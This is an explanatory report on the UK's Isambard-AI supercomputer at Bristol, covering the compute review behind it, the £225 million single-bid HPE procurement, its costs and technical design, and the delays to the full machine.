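# Isambard-AI: the UK's 2023 purchase of an AI supercomputer from HPE and Nvidia

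## Why the government decided to buy an AI supercomputer

Isambard-AI is a supercomputer for artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Bristol. The British government paid for it, and the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around 5,448 chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI hardware. It is named after Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the Victorian engineer who designed Bristol's suspension bridge. The government announced the project in September 2023 and committed £225 million to it on 1 November, the opening day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government initially decided to buy the machine because university researchers had too few chips, but by the summit ministers were presenting it mainly as a tool for checking whether advanced AI is safe.

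### Compute, GPUs and supercomputers

"Compute" means processing power, and also the machines that supply it. Engineers measure it in flops, or floating point operations per second, where one operation is roughly one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), which led to the purchase, puts a leading smartphone at about a trillion flops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion flops, and an exaflop is a million trillion.

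The number of calculations a computer can do per second depends on precision, meaning how many binary digits it uses for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers. AI training can use less precise numbers, down to 8 bits, which the same chip processes much faster. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives the machine's speed as over 250 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and over 21 exaflops in 8-bit, about 80 times as fast. Comparing one machine's 8-bit speed with another's 64-bit speed is therefore meaningless.

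Most computers do their general work on a central processing unit (CPU). A graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw images, is more specialised and does many simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model consists largely of such calculations, so GPUs do it far faster than CPUs and with less energy. (Policy documents often speak of "accelerators", a term that covers GPUs and other specialised chips.) A supercomputer joins hundreds or thousands of processors through a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. GPUs that share the training of a large model have to exchange results constantly, so a thousand of them scattered across university departments cannot do the job of a thousand in one room.

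### The shortage

In 2022 the government asked a panel of five to work out what computing the country would need over the next decade. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led the panel. It reported in March 2023 that British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, then the standard chip for serious AI work. Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, had about 14,000, and Perlmutter in the United States had 6,000, though both were shared with other sciences. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had used 21,400 in 2022. Britain's most powerful public computer, ARCHER2, ranked 28th in the world and ran on CPUs.

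This had several causes. Public bodies bought machines without a common plan, and mostly for simulation. Research grants tended to pay for small systems that served one laboratory. The national facilities with GPUs were full or oversubscribed, and researchers told the panel that renting from commercial cloud companies cost too much at scale. Some borrowed computing time from companies instead, which made them less independent, and the panel thought this was bad for oversight and safety. British users could still apply for some European Union machines, but many of those were due to close by 2027 and Britain had no right to use their successors.

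Researchers at Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind found a way to use neural networks to solve the basic equation of quantum chemistry. The work took 850,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) on a German supercomputer. The same job would have taken five weeks on 1,000 GPUs, with no one else able to use them. The UK government's review judged that no British public facility could have supported the work.

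### What the review recommended

The sixth of the panel's ten recommendations was to create a national AI Research Resource (AIRR) with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators, ready by summer 2023. Academic and commercial users would share it, with datasets and skilled staff to help them. It was meant to give every AI researcher in the country enough compute for exploratory work, with capacity left for large training runs.

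The panel arrived at 3,000 chips by looking at existing supply, what competitor countries were buying, and the scale of recent academic models. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months. Chinese academics and a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s in just over two months. If the work divided perfectly, 3,000 A100s could repeat either run in about a fortnight. That would put British universities level with the best public efforts abroad but well behind private companies. The AI developer Anthropic had recently suggested that the American public sector would need about 100,000 top chips to compete with private laboratories.

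The panel also made a political argument, that Britain could not steer the most advanced AI in line with its own values without enough compute. It wanted a separate exascale machine, one capable of an exaflop, to serve all the sciences by 2026. Since large systems take time to build, it suggested renting cloud capacity for AI in the meantime.

The panel discussed risk in only one short paragraph, where it suggested that the government might consider ethics and safety oversight of AI research, and might support research into ways of monitoring how developers use compute to train advanced systems. Its recommendation on AI compute included neither idea.

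In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and three other AI policy specialists welcomed the AIRR but called the report a missed opportunity because it left out how to make sure that people use compute responsibly. The five worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and OpenAI. GovAI published the response with a note that they were not speaking for the organisation. In formal evidence, GovAI had already urged the review panel to encourage safeguards against misuse.

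Their case rests on a property of hardware. Chips are easy to count, hard to copy and concentrated in few places, whereas data, algorithms and talent are not. A government can therefore watch the few very large training runs and leave everyone else alone. They made four proposals:

- Users who want more of the AIRR's compute should accept more duties, such as showing responsible use or submitting their systems to outside review.
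- AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them.
- Compute providers should check who their largest customers are, as banks do.
- The AIRR should give academics access to companies' finished models, so that they could scrutinise them without having to train their own.

Only the first and last proposals concerned the AIRR itself. A public machine of 3,000 chips would have been much smaller than the systems on which companies trained their leading models, so conditions on its users would have missed most of the training runs that worried the critics. Reporting and customer checks would have covered those runs, but they required regulation or a deal with industry, neither of which the government could get by buying a computer. Only the first proposal bore directly on the purchase, and it would have cost little to adopt.

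There is no sign that the government answered the letter. Before the review came out, a minister promised Parliament a response to it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. The review's official page, the UK government's *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022), lists no response and was last updated on 6 March 2023, to add the report. The panel had wanted a national roadmap by spring 2024. The government published it in July 2025 as the *UK Compute Roadmap*.

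### The money

In March 2023, before giving any written reply, the government committed £900 million to computing, covering both the exascale machine and AI, according to *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The AIRR's share was £100 million. On 1 November the government tripled that to £300 million, which *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, from the public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes as the budget for a first phase. The money was to pay for Isambard-AI and a smaller machine at Cambridge called Dawn, with over 1,000 Intel chips. In its announcement, the government did not say whether the extra £200 million was part of the £900 million or in addition to it.

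Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, gave a different total, reporting that a £250 million investment had backed the initial stage, meaning the same two machines. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), however, described them as the "first £300 million phase".

Salmon gives no breakdown and does not explain the £50 million difference. The two figures most likely count different things over different periods. For Isambard-AI alone, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the hardware and building at over £200 million, and the total at over £300 million with five or six years of electricity and staff. Running costs like these could easily explain the difference, as could a gap between budget and spending, but that is a guess. The government announced the £300 million figure in 2023 and should be judged against it.

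### How Bristol got the machine

By the time officials started looking for a site, it was too late to meet the review's deadline of summer 2023, but the next steps were quick. This account comes from McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, who ran the project at Bristol, so it gives the winner's view. It names no other candidates.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| Start of July | Officials canvass supercomputer operators: can anyone provide space, power and support for a large AI facility within 12 months? |
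| Mid-July | Bristol proposes a machine of 3,000 GPUs |
| 18 August | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) holds its first call with Bristol |
| Following weeks | DSIT asks for the largest system that the site's power supply allows |
| 13 September | The government announces that Bristol will host Isambard-AI |

Bristol could agree to host Isambard-AI because it was already preparing a site for Isambard 3, a conventional CPU supercomputer. The usual site, at the Met Office in Exeter, was no longer available, so the university had found a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of Bristol. It planned to house Isambard 3 there in a modular data centre, delivered by lorry in factory-made parts. Planning permission took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. The car park had room for a second machine and could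 supply up to 5 megawatts of electricity.

The 5-megawatt power supply determined the size of Isambard-AI. Bristol first proposed 3,000 chips, the review's minimum. DSIT then asked the team to use the full 5 megawatts, and HPE and Nvidia found that this could support 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 superchips, each of which combines a GPU and a CPU. That works out at a little over 900 watts per superchip, including its share of cooling, storage and networking. The machine was therefore four-fifths larger than Bristol had first proposed, without any new estimate of what researchers needed.

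HPE won the contract for the £225 million machine in mid-October. DSIT must therefore have decided some weeks before the summit to spend far more than the March figure of £100 million, though the minister presented the increase there as news.

### What the government said it was for

The UK government's September announcement, *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*, presented the machine mainly as a way to advance research and industry. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, spoke of scientific discovery and of keeping the country at the forefront of AI development. The government also said the facility would support work on the "potential and safe use" of AI, and Donelan mentioned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team under the investor Ian Hogarth that the government had set up that year to assess the most advanced models. The announcement's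 final paragraph was about the coming summit.

Seven weeks later, the government reversed the order. Its *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, published on the first day of the summit, begins with the Taskforce and leading researchers using the new supercomputers to analyse the safety of advanced models, followed by drug discovery and clean energy. Donelan now spoke of cementing Britain's place as a world leader in AI safety. The government promised that the machines would be running from summer 2024, but the full Isambard-AI was about a year late.

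It also promised the Taskforce priority access for its work on dangers such as AI that helps people develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. It promised that the AIRR would support research by the new AI Safety Institute, the government body for testing advanced AI that grew out of the Taskforce. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the initials AISI are used for both names.

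The machine was the same in both announcements, and HPE already had the contract by the second. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues write that safety and trustworthiness became a priority for the AIRR because the announcement came just before the summit. On the day of the summit, STFC (2023), the research council that runs several national laboratories, still described the AIRR as computing capacity for public researchers, academia and industry. Safety had been among the stated purposes since September, but the case for buying the machine rested on the shortage of chips and did not depend on the summit.

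The UK government also did not specify how many GPU-hours, what share of the machine or what period of time its promise of priority covered. It promised priority to the Taskforce by name, but only "support" to the Institute that was about to replace it.

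## The competition, the contract and the cost

The University of Bristol invited bids for Isambard-AI on 13 September 2023, the day the government named it as host, and gave suppliers two weeks to reply. HPE sent the only bid and won a contract worth £175.875 million before 20% value added tax (VAT). Most of the public detail about the competition comes from the university's transparency notice of 10 November 2023. Public bodies publish these notices before signing a contract so that rivals can object.

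### Seven invited, one bid

British public bodies normally have to advertise a purchase of this size to the whole market. They can avoid this by using a framework agreement, a standing arrangement with suppliers who have already competed to join it. The buyer holds a mini-competition among those suppliers, and the winner signs a "call-off" contract based on the framework's terms.

Bristol used a framework for servers and storage set up by the Southern Universities Purchasing Consortium (SUPC), a buying group for universities. Lot 4 of the framework covered high-performance computing. SUPC's *Servers Storage Solutions National Agreement* (2024) lists seven suppliers in that lot: Dell, Fujitsu, HPE, Lenovo, NEC, Supermicro and XMA. The university sent its request for proposals to all seven.

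| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 September | The university sends out the request for proposals |
| 27 September, 5pm | Bids close, with one received |
| 2 October | The university finishes its evaluation |
| 18 October | It sends letters to the Lot 4 suppliers for a voluntary standstill, a pause in which they can object |
| 23 October | UKRI and its sponsor department agree the terms of the funding |
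| 31 October | The standstill ends |
| 1 November | The government and HPE announce the award |
| 10 November | The university publishes the transparency notice |

The university set bidders 18 mandatory requirements, each marked pass or fail. They included a large GPU system, a smaller one for early access, a fast network, storage, security monitoring, five years of support and eventual decommissioning. The supplier also had to deliver the machine in "one or more self-contained units", which in practice meant providing the data centre as well. More than 150 GPUs had to arrive in early 2024 so that a first phase could be running by the end of March.

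Two weeks was very little time to design all this for a car park. The university offered every Lot 4 supplier a site visit, but HPE had a clear head start because it was already supplying Isambard 3 for the same place. The University of Bristol (2024) valued the Isambard 3 contract at £7.65 million in its contract notice, so the new contract was 23 times as large.

The university then scored the bid on features that were desirable but not compulsory. Technical capability made up 80% of the quality score, contract and account management 10%, and sustainability 10%. *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre* (Alam, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) lists what the purchase secured on sustainability, including an estimate of the greenhouse gases from making the equipment and a report on responsibility in the supply chain.

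The notice gives the price weighting as "80/20" without explaining it. Since the three quality criteria already add up to 100%, the most likely meaning is 80% for quality overall and 20% for price. If so, Bristol gave price less weight than SUPC, which had used 70% and 30% when it chose the framework's Lot 4 suppliers. HPE was the only bidder, so the weighting could not have changed the result. The larger problem was that the university had no other offer against which to check HPE's price.

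### The legal basis

The university relied on regulation 33 of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governs framework agreements. It argued that SUPC's 2021 advertisement for the framework covered the contracts that universities later made under it, so Isambard-AI needed no advertisement of its own. SUPC had confirmed that the contracts awarded so far, including this one, totalled less than the framework's estimated value of £500 million. The university had altered the standard terms but considered the changes too minor to require a new competition.

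The size of the contract is a weak point in this argument. SUPC's *Servers Storage Solutions National Agreement* (2021), the original advertisement, divides the £500 million into five lots of £100 million. Isambard-AI exceeded the estimate for Lot 4 by three-quarters and used 35% of the estimate for the entire framework. A company that ignored a £100 million lot for university computing in 2021 could hardly have guessed that it would lead to a national AI machine. The university compared the contract with the framework's total, but a challenger could have compared it with the estimate for the lot. It is unclear from the two SUPC notices which figure was binding.

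In September 2025, SUPC replaced Lot 4 with a separate framework for high-performance computing. According to SUPC's *High Performance Computing Framework HPC now live*, the new framework has a high spending threshold for expensive systems.

The transparency notice is also contradictory. The standard reason selected on the form is that the purchase "falls outside the scope of application of the regulations", but the university wrote that it complied with them.

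The date of signature is less clear. The notice gives 18 October as the "date of conclusion of the contract", but more than three weeks after that date it describes the contract as "ready for signature". The date matters because, under the 2015 regulations, a buyer who publishes a transparency notice and then waits at least ten days before signing is protected against a court later cancelling the contract for lack of advertising. A contract signed on 18 October would not have had that protection.

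The university probably signed later. It sent the standstill letters on 18 October, so the form most likely records the decision to award the contract. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also write that the team went from signing the contract to having a working installation in under four months. They powered up the first phase on 26 March 2024, so the university would have signed in the last days of November at the earliest.

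Ministers had named HPE as the supplier at an international summit nine days before the notice appeared. The standstill period for Lot 4 suppliers had already ended by then, but companies outside the framework had no formal opportunity to object until after the announcement.

### What HPE and Nvidia each supplied

The university's contract is with Hewlett-Packard Limited, HPE's British company. Nvidia is not a party to it. The university expected HPE to use subcontractors, and Nvidia's chips came as part of HPE's system. HPE supplied the computer cabinets, the modular data centre and the network that connects the chips. It had developed part of the network technology at its Bristol laboratories, according to HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023).

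McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give technical reasons for both choices. They considered Nvidia's H100 the most capable GPU with mature AI software in the third quarter of 2023. The GH200 combines an H100 with a CPU and uses less energy to move data between them than a conventional pairing does. Space was also limited, as the car park had about 550 square metres for more than 5,000 chips and their power and cooling equipment. HPE could fit 440 superchips in a cabinet, while the Nvidia design that the team used as a comparison held 32.

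These reasons explain why HPE's offer suited the site. With only one bid, however, the university could judge whether the offer was good but had no way to find out whether another supplier could have matched it or charged less. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer* reports that at the machine's official opening, Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, described "a really quick procurement" that had brought in HPE's best offering with Nvidia's best technology.

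### What the contract price covers

Dividing the contract by the number of superchips gives:

£175,875,000 ÷ 5,448 = about £32,300 per superchip

This is a price for the whole system, so each £32,300 includes a share of the data centre, network, storage, software and five years of support. University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* quotes the director's estimate that one superchip is worth about £25,000. At that price the chips alone would come to:

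£25,000 × 5,448 = £136.2 million

That would leave £39.7 million, or 23% of the contract, for everything else. The split is only a rough guide, because the director was speaking on a podcast in 2026, and HPE may have paid Nvidia a different price in 2023.

VAT probably accounts for most of the gap between the contract and the £225 million that the government announced:

£175.875 million × 1.20 = £211.05 million

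Just under £14 million of the £225 million remained for other costs if the university had to pay VAT on HPE's contract and could not reclaim it, or £49 million if it paid no VAT. The first case fits better with McIntosh-Smith and colleagues' figure of over £200 million for hardware and building, because HPE's contract covered most of this and exceeds £200 million only with VAT. This is an inference, since neither they nor the transparency notice states whether the university paid the tax.

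Some of the remainder went on building work. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Consultant Team RIBA 0-3* (2024) records a £343,000 contract with Kendall Kingscott for construction consultancy. A notice on Contracts Finder (2026), the government's register of public contracts, shows that the fee for a cost consultant on the works rose from £21,900 to £27,900.

### Running costs, and two different sums of £300 million

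The £300 million AIRR budget is easy to confuse with the lifetime cost of Isambard-AI alone, which is also over £300 million.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £175.9 million | The HPE contract before VAT |
| £211.1 million | The same contract with 20% VAT, if payable |
| £225 million | The government's announced investment in Isambard-AI |
| £300 million | The AIRR budget, covering Isambard-AI and Dawn |
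| Over £300 million | Building Isambard-AI and running it for five or six years |

TechFinitive reports that the government is paying £75 million for five years of running costs on top of the £225 million. £75 million is also what remains of the AIRR budget after Isambard-AI's £225 million. The same money could not have paid for both Dawn and Isambard-AI's running costs, so either the running costs come from a separate budget or TechFinitive confused the two.

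The amount is plausible. A machine drawing 5 megawatts continuously uses about 219 million kilowatt-hours in five years. At an assumed 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £55 million and leave £20 million for everything else, mainly a team that has grown to about 35 people. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also say power is the largest running cost, followed by staff.

The grant covers both building and running the machine. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant agreement, lists hardware, software, installation, site preparation, utilities, security and staff. The grant runs from October 2023 to December 2029, with a possible extra year.

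### Later purchases

The original system did not include enough long-term storage for datasets that researchers were not actively using, so the University of Bristol (2026) awarded Dell an £11.6 million contract for more, again through a framework. The contract runs to the end of 2030, a year beyond the initial grant period. The new storage is to work with both Isambard-AI and Isambard 3.

The university is also building a facility beside the supercomputer to house a large data store, and its first contract for this was also rushed. In February 2026 it hired Oakland Construction, without a competition, to design the facility and handle planning for £48,000 before VAT. The University of Bristol's *Design and Build Consultant including Planning Application Services and Principal Designer Role* (2026) justifies the direct award by "extreme and unavoidable urgency". The government had awarded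 the funding in December 2025 and wanted the works finished by 31 March 2026. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Data Facility (AIDF) Main Contractor Appointment* (2026) followed in March and covers a concrete base, service connections and fencing.

Stotles' *Isambard AIDF Contract Change v2* records that the university later revised the value and completion date of the data facility works. There appears to be no published notice of a change to HPE's contract for the supercomputer.

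### Did the competition need to be so fast?

The process can be criticised because the university committed £176 million of public money after receiving only one bid. The short deadline favoured the company that already knew the site, and only companies that had joined the framework could bid. Six of the seven suppliers did not. Their reasons are not public, but they may have lacked a suitable machine, been unable to get the chips or run out of time.

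The university, however, had little control over the timetable. DSIT had wanted a working facility within 12 months, and the grant schedule required the first phase by 31 March 2024 and the rest by 30 September. Few companies could have supplied thousands of advanced chips, a liquid-cooled supercomputer and a building to house it by those dates. The university gave all seven suppliers the same deadline. It also observed a standstill period for objections, which it regarded as voluntary.

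Urgency justifies a short bidding period for the first phase better than for the whole machine. The first 168 superchips made up 3% of the system and had to be running within six months. The university could have ordered those quickly and given suppliers another month to bid for the other 5,280. That might have delayed the full machine by a month, but it was a year late anyway. However, splitting the order might have left the university with systems from two suppliers that worked badly together, and ordering later might have meant a longer wait for chips. The grant also required both phases in 2024, so the university would have needed DSIT's agreement to a slower schedule.

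DSIT planned more preparation for its next large AIRR purchase, a cloud computing contract worth an estimated £214 million before VAT. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026) invited suppliers to comment on the plan, including whether the timetable was realistic, before a two-stage competition. DSIT still chose to use a framework and allowed only a week for comments, but asking about the timetable before the competition would have been valuable in Bristol.

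### American chips and British suppliers

Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips, objected to foreign supply before the tender. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Nigel Toon, wrote to the prime minister about the new computing budget. In *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute*, Toon (2023) warned that Nvidia would quickly absorb the money unless the government reserved a large share for British suppliers. He offered up to 3,000 of Graphcore's processors, already installed at a data centre in South Wales. The government's review had recommended the same number of chips, though one Graphcore processor was not necessarily equal to one Nvidia GPU.

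Toon also argued that Nvidia had supplied British researchers with cheap GPUs to shape their habits, so that popular AI tools came to suit GPUs better than other designs. He had a commercial interest in the argument, but the effect he described did influence the purchase, because Bristol wanted chips with mature software and Nvidia's had it. A less familiar chip might have given the country more choice of supplier in the long run but made the machine harder to use in its first years.

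The tender ruled out Graphcore's offer. The review had called for "accelerators", which could have included Graphcore's processors, but the university required a GPU-based system. Graphcore was not a Lot 4 supplier, and any Lot 4 supplier that proposed its chips would have failed the GPU requirement. The main makers of suitable GPUs, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, are all American, so the requirement made the system dependent on American chips. That would have been the same if Fujitsu or XMA had won.

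Press reports suggest that the choice may have narrowed further before the bidding. Alliance News' *UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips* (2023), citing the Telegraph, reported on 20 August that officials were talking to Nvidia, AMD and Intel about equipment for the AIRR. Readly's *Government orders 5,000 GPUs for ‘BritGPT’* (2023), a magazine item also based on the Telegraph, said the government had "reportedly already moved" to acquire 5,000 Nvidia GPUs, close to the number Bristol eventually received. An arrangement with Nvidia before September would have reduced the competition to a choice of who assembled the machine. The reports do not prove that such an arrangement existed, and HPE's contract price worked out at £32,300 per superchip, so it clearly included the chips.

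The government has since moved towards Toon's position. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore. In June 2026, The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* reported that ministers wanted to use public purchases to keep other chip companies in the country. The government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, published the same month, commits £750 million to another national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. Of this, £400 million is for next-generation chips, including £150 million promised in advance for new designs. The government wants British-designed chips to be a crucial part of the machine, but British companies will have to compete for the orders.

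## Building the machine: the promised and the actual timetable

HPE and the university powered up the first 168 superchips on 26 March 2024, five days before the grant's deadline. Researchers could not use the full machine until August 2025, about a year later than the government had promised. The finished machine has roughly the hardware that the Bristol team promised in conference slides published by STFC (2023): 5,448 superchips, more than 200 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and about 25 petabytes of fast storage.

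### Inside the machine

The superchips sit in 1,362 nodes, each a single computer with four superchips. According to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025), every superchip has 120 gigabytes of memory for its CPU and 96 for its GPU. A node therefore has 864 gigabytes, which its processors can use as one pool. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one GPU's own memory but fits easily in a node's. Training needs several times more memory than storing the model, so large training runs use many nodes.

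HPE's Slingshot network joins the nodes, and each superchip has its own connection to it at 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the link between the CPU and GPU inside a superchip at about 900 gigabytes a second, which is 36 times as fast. Programs therefore run best when they keep most of their traffic inside a superchip.

Isambard-AI has two storage systems, both built from flash drives. The larger one, from HPE, holds about 20 petabytes and should be able to read up to 2,500 gigabytes a second. It feeds data to the GPUs and stores checkpoints, saved copies that let a training run restart after a fault. The smaller one, from the storage company VAST, holds about 3.5 petabytes and can keep different groups' data apart, which matters for medical and commercial work.

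The team also wanted the machine to suit people who had only used commercial clouds. Supercomputer users traditionally type commands and submit jobs to a queue. Isambard-AI also offers notebooks that run in a web browser, and it accepts containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. In ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith says that cloud users can "pretty much" take their code and run it straight away. That is a little optimistic, because the machine has Arm-based CPUs, so users must rebuild any software compiled for the more common x86 chips.

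### Why modules and liquid cooling helped

A factory can build a modular data centre and test its equipment while contractors prepare the ground, whereas a conventional data centre needs a building before anyone can install a computer. Work on the concrete base for phase 1 began in the last week of November 2023. Lorries delivered the module in parts on 11 March 2024, the team assembled it in 24 hours, and installation of the computers began the next day. Two weeks later all 168 superchips were running the factory tests again.

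Phase 1 shares its module with Isambard 3. Phase 2 has its own, which the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* compares to four large shipping containers joined together. The university estimates that modular construction cut construction emissions by 72% compared with a traditional data centre.

Liquid cooling allowed so many chips to fit in the car park. Liquid carries heat away far better than air, so the chips can sit closer together. Coolant runs through metal plates that touch the processors, then releases its heat outside and returns. Each phase 2 cabinet can draw up to 400 kilowatts, compared with 55 kilowatts for a rack in the original air-cooled design for Isambard 3. Twelve cabinets hold all 5,280 phase 2 superchips, in a data hall that the University of Bristol says is about 12 metres square.

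The cooling system can take in water as warm as 32°C. Bristol's air is nearly always cool enough to provide that, so the designers expected to need refrigeration only 2% of the time. The university reports that cooling adds about 6% to the power the computers use, below its target of 10%. It says that air-cooled supercomputers traditionally add 90% to 100%, but efficient modern air-cooled sites add much less.

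The 2023 slides also promised to reuse the waste heat. In June 2025 the university was still saying that the design made this possible.

In a presentation, the University of Bristol (2024) estimated that an equivalent system in Nvidia's own layout would have drawn 13 megawatts, compared with 5 for HPE's design. According to a disclaimer on the slide, the estimate draws on public data "and ChatGPT responses". It is not credible, because it implies about 2.5 kilowatts per superchip. That is more than three times what phase 1 drew per superchip in testing, and a different cabinet could not account for the difference.

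### What the speed figures measure

The 64-bit figure comes from Linpack, the benchmark behind the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, in which a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Isambard-AI reached 216.5 petaflops, 78% of the theoretical maximum for the chips used in the test.

Not all of them did. TOP500 counts processor cores, and the phase 1 entry on TOP500 works out at 204 cores per superchip:

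34,272 ÷ 168 = 204

1,028,160 ÷ 204 = 5,040 superchips in the test of the full machine

At the same speed, all 5,448 chips together would reach about 234 petaflops. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues' 2024 figure of over 250 petaflops is therefore correct only as a theoretical maximum.

The 8-bit figure of 21 exaflops is also theoretical: it is the number of GPUs multiplied by a rated speed of about 4 petaflops each. The university's 2024 presentation also gives a figure of 10.4 exaflops for phase 2, based on half that speed per chip. The difference is probably due to structured sparsity, a feature of Nvidia's chips that doubles the rated speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Most training does not meet that condition, so about 10 exaflops is a more realistic ceiling. Real programs run well below either figure because chips spend time waiting for data.

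At the launch, McIntosh-Smith told eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* that the machine could train the latest models, with a trillion parameters, in two or three weeks. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check this:

calculations needed = 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text in the training data

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training a model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 2.9 trillion trillion calculations, or 17 days at a sustained 2 exaflops. A model that used all trillion parameters at once would take about 17 months to train on the same text. The claim is therefore reasonable for the first kind of model, if nobody else uses the machine during training.

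### The dates

| Milestone | Promised or forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 running | By 31 March 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| First users on phase 1 | May or June 2024 | Probably July 2024 |
| Phase 2 hardware on site | Summer or autumn 2024 | Installed early 2025 |
| Full machine running | Summer 2024 (ministers), 30 September 2024 (grant), end of 2024 (Bristol, in April 2024) | Launched 17 July 2025 |
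| Full machine open to users | No separate date | August 2025 |

The university's 2026 retrospective dates the arrival of the phase 1 module to "late 2024", which must be wrong. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues described the delivery within a month of it, and phase 1 appeared in the June 2024 TOP500 list with a measured speed. The retrospective also dates the installation of the phase 1 computer to early 2024, months before its own date for the arrival of the module that housed it. The "late 2024" date may be a mix-up with phase 2, whose module could well have arrived then.

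The first outside users are harder to date, but the best estimate is July 2024, about three months after the machine was switched on. GW4's *Phase one of Isambard-AI launches into Top500 and Green500*, from the alliance of four universities behind the earlier Isambard machines, reported that phase 1 "officially goes live" when the June 2024 rankings appeared, but that seems to have meant that the computer was working. The university's presentation gives May 2024 for configuring the service and July for bringing in early users. Its list of projects includes BritLLM, a language model led by University College London, so these users were not all from Bristol. The retrospective puts early access in late 2024, but the university's 2025 account agrees with the summer date.

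### Why the full machine was late

In mid-2024 the university still expected the rest of the chips later that summer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK's fastest supercomputer Isambard-AI comes online* and McIntosh-Smith's comments to The Stack. The university's 2024 presentation gives autumn for phase 2, but installation took place in early 2025. There appears to be no published explanation for the delay.

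Chip supply may have been one cause. The Stack noted that Nvidia was struggling to meet demand, though it did not link this to Bristol's order. The site may have been another. According to the retrospective, the main construction work took place in mid-2024, when the chips were supposed to arrive. Phase 1 had used a module already designed for Isambard 3, whereas phase 2 needed a new compound with far more power and cooling equipment. The success of phase 1 was therefore poor evidence that a system 31 times as large could be ready in the same year.

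Late hardware caused only part of the delay. After installation, the team spent about half a year bringing the system into operation and running acceptance tests before the first users got access.

The change of government probably made no difference to Isambard-AI. Labour took office in July 2024 and in August withdrew other computing plans it had inherited, including the exascale machine for Edinburgh. Salmon recalls that the new government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for Edinburgh. Isambard-AI, however, already had a grant and a signed contract. Its schedule had also begun to slip before August, and the university eventually received every superchip it had ordered.

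By the launch, Labour had adopted the project. In the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs*, ministers celebrated the AIRR as "fully up and running" and promised to expand it twenty-fold by 2030. They also revived the plan for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

### Late, but still fast

The University of Bristol says supercomputers of this kind typically take three to five years from funding to deployment. Isambard-AI took 23 months from DSIT's first call with Bristol to the formal launch, which fits the "just under 24 months" its vice-chancellor gave that day. The university also says it built the machine in under 18 months, but that is true only if the count starts around the beginning of 2024, after HPE had won the contract and work on the site had begun.

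Bristol has an obvious interest in this comparison, but London Economics, the consultancy the government commissioned to evaluate the AIRR, reached a similar view. Salmon reports that the consultants called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the usual pace of government infrastructure. Their finding covers both Dawn and Isambard-AI, and is based on a comparison with other public projects, not with the project's own timetable.

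Both judgements are fair, but at full use phase 2 would have provided a little under 40 million GPU-hours in the ten months between the grant's deadline and the first users. The grant ends in December 2029 unless the government extends it, so the delay cut the full machine's funded life from just over five years to less than four and a half. The chips were also ageing, and by the time of the launch McIntosh-Smith was already discussing Nvidia's next generation as a possible upgrade.

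### World rankings and energy efficiency

The Bristol team promised in 2023 that the machine would be in the world's top ten for general scientific computing. It entered the TOP500 in 11th place in June 2025 and was still 11th that November. A year later it had fallen to 15th, according to Salmon. TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* reports that the government nevertheless announced a return to the "global top 10 for public supercomputing". That claim depends on leaving out privately owned machines, which the TOP500 includes.

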